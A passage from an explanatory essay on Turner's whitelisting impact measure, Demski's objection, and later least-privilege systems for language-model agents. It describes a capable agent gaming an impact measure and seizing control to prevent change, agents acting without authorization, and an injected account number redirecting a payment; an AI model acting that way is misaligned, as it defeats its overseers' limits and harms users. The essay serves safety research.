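Demski objected to the proposal as soon as it appeared. He understood Turner to be claiming that whitelisting would help with housecleaning robots but would stop helping before superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). Demski thought it best to discourage the field from counting such work as AI safety research.

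Demski's technical argument was that measures of impact that work for weak agents are easy to invent. A very capable agent searches much harder for ways to score well and will find clever plans that count as low-impact but aren't what anyone intended. He thought the interesting problem was to define low impact precisely enough to prevent this, which whitelisting didn't attempt. He considered clinginess its most damning fault, because a sufficiently capable agent might try to take control of everything within reach to install devices that prevent change.

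He also worried that a large literature on keeping today's robots from breaking vases could make people think they had taken enough precautions. Outsiders might find it hard to tell this work from research on existential risk, he thought, and might one day give it money meant for that research.

Turner replied that Demski's argument would count against any research that doesn't solve a major alignment problem all at once, possibly including work at OpenAI and DeepMind. He did not expect DeepMind to implement whitelisting and conclude that it was ready to switch on a superintelligence. He thought the post might even attract people who worked on present-day systems. They would first think whitelisting only needed some engineering, then discover why it fails.

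He also defended publishing imperfect results. He hadn't realized at the outset how important clinginess was, and there was little literature on impact measures. In the original post, he argued that flaws are easier to find in an idea like whitelisting than in an abstract one like particle displacement, because people can imagine themselves in the agent's position. His later work supports this, since he moved from clinginess to scapegoating in two weeks and reached a different theory eleven weeks after that.

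Other participants defended him. One pointed out that companies would pay for short-term safety work anyway, and that excluding the people who did it might antagonize them or tempt them to exaggerate how well their methods would scale. Another argued that solutions to hard engineering problems consist largely of smaller solutions and the lessons learned from attempting them.

Demski agreed with this last point. He said he had been provoked by Turner's confidence that whitelisting would contribute meaningfully to short- and medium-term safety, and wouldn't have objected if Turner had presented it as something interesting that doesn't work. He also apologized for antagonizing a newcomer. But he didn't withdraw the technical argument, and he still thought exploratory work should be justified by what it might eventually contribute to reducing existential risk.

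A later commenter questioned the assumption that household robots and superintelligence need different solutions. The commenter argued that getting a robot to respect all the relevant moral constraints, let people switch it off and work reliably in many kinds of home would be so hard that any solution would probably still work for AI somewhat more intelligent than humans. That may be true, but whitelisting did not solve all of those problems.

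The objection probably influenced what Turner did next. In September he listed requirements for measures that would be safe in arbitrarily powerful agents, and he credited Demski with one of them. The new post opened by quoting a requirement that no clever strategy should be able to evade the measure, which is close to Demski's standard.

Similar doubts extended to all impact measures. *best reasons for pessimism about impact measures* quotes Oliver Habryka's explanation of a grant to Turner, in which he said that such work was very unlikely to produce much concrete progress on the core problems of alignment. Several researchers he had talked to agreed, though others whose judgment he trusted were excited about Turner's work. Turner received the grant despite these doubts.

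Demski's argument gives people who worry about superintelligence a reason to ignore whitelisting, but not a company that makes household robots, because the company only needs a method that works for the robots it sells.

### What was missing in 2018

The technology was a more serious obstacle for such a company. Networks in 2018 could outline and track objects, but the robot also had to recognize an object after it had changed, remember it while looking elsewhere, and predict the effects of its own actions.

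Outlining objects is now much easier, but the tests of vision and world models described earlier suggest that the rest was still difficult in 2026. The newest models may do better than those tested.

Better perception won't remove all of the obstacles, however. A robot that recognizes every object perfectly still can't tell from images whether it may burn a particular sheet of paper, or whether it or its owner is responsible for a broken glass.

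Progress in AI may also have reduced the demand for whitelists. A robot controlled by a general model might not need a list if the model has already learned that people don't want their vases broken. Designers may still want a whitelist as a second safeguard if they aren't sure the model will act on what it has learned.

Poor perception explains the lack of a household robot that uses whitelisting. In grid worlds and SafeLife, though, the program can supply every object's class directly, so perception can't explain why nobody tested whitelisting further in simulation. That has more to do with Turner's change of mind.

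### Learning permissions from logs

Software agents avoid much of the perception problem, but nobody can write out their list of allowed changes in advance either. Turner learned his list from examples for this reason.

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) describes this difficulty in terms of least privilege, the principle that a program should have only the access it needs for its job. Somebody normally writes a policy that grants this access, such as the rules for which files an Android app can reach. A language-model agent can do so many things that no single policy fits it. It also has no developer to write the policy, only a user who types a request and may know nothing about security. As a result, agents typically have access to every tool, whether or not the task needs it, and providers advise users to enable tools only as needed.

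One answer is to learn the limits from earlier behavior. Agent-Sentry, which Sequeira and colleagues introduced in 2026, seems to be the closest system to a whitelist. According to *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to record what agents do, Agent-Sentry restricts tool calls according to learned behavior and the user's intent, and tracks where the information in each call came from. Suppose a payment assistant has always taken account numbers from its user's requests. A rule learned from those runs could stop a payment to an account number that came from a web page, even though the assistant is allowed to make payments.

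Like whitelisting, this approach treats past behavior as the standard and departures from it as suspect. It probably has some of the same weaknesses, since an unnoticed mistake in the records could become a permission, and a harmless but unusual request could fall outside the limits. But taking the user's intent into account could make the permissions more specific, whereas Turner's whitelist can't allow a change for one task and forbid it for another.

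*SafeCoEvo* (2026) describes a system that learns from feedback on completed runs. When an agent has deleted, sent or bought something without authorization, for instance, the system can store a short written lesson about what the agent should have left alone. The system is instructed to make lessons general enough to reuse and to include harmless exceptions, so that the agent doesn't become too reluctant to act. A later run receives a lesson only if the system's search selects it. Since many lessons come from failures, they are closer to a list of forbidden actions than to a whitelist.

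The main difference from Turner's proposal is that these systems mostly restrict actions, whereas a whitelist restricts effects. Suppose the approved runs show an agent starting a test script every night, and then somebody edits the script so that it also empties a database. The agent's action looks the same, so a rule about actions may well allow it. A rule about effects would register the change from a full database to an empty one, whichever command caused it. But a program can check an action before the agent takes it, whereas it has to predict the effects or wait until they have happened.

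*Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (Tu and Tu, 2026) describes a framework that assesses each action along six dimensions of risk, both before the agent carries it out and afterward from its observed effects. (MCP is a common way of connecting models to tools.) The framework compares the result with the authority the task requires, and training then teaches the agent to use less authority beyond that. This is quite close to Turner's penalty, except that the limits for each task are set in advance instead of learned from approved runs.

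| | Where the limits come from | What they cover | How they work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turner's whitelist | Trusted recordings | Effects | Penalty during training |
| Agent-Sentry | Earlier behavior and the user's intent | Tool calls | Restriction during use |
| *SafeCoEvo* | Feedback on completed runs | Mostly actions | Written lessons during use |
| Tu and Tu | Limits set for each task | Actions and effects | Penalty during training |

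Turner proposed learning limits from approved examples and penalizing unlisted effects, but none of the three newer systems combines the two. Tu and Tu conclude that an agent trained to show restraint still needs permission checks and a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the damage the agent can do.
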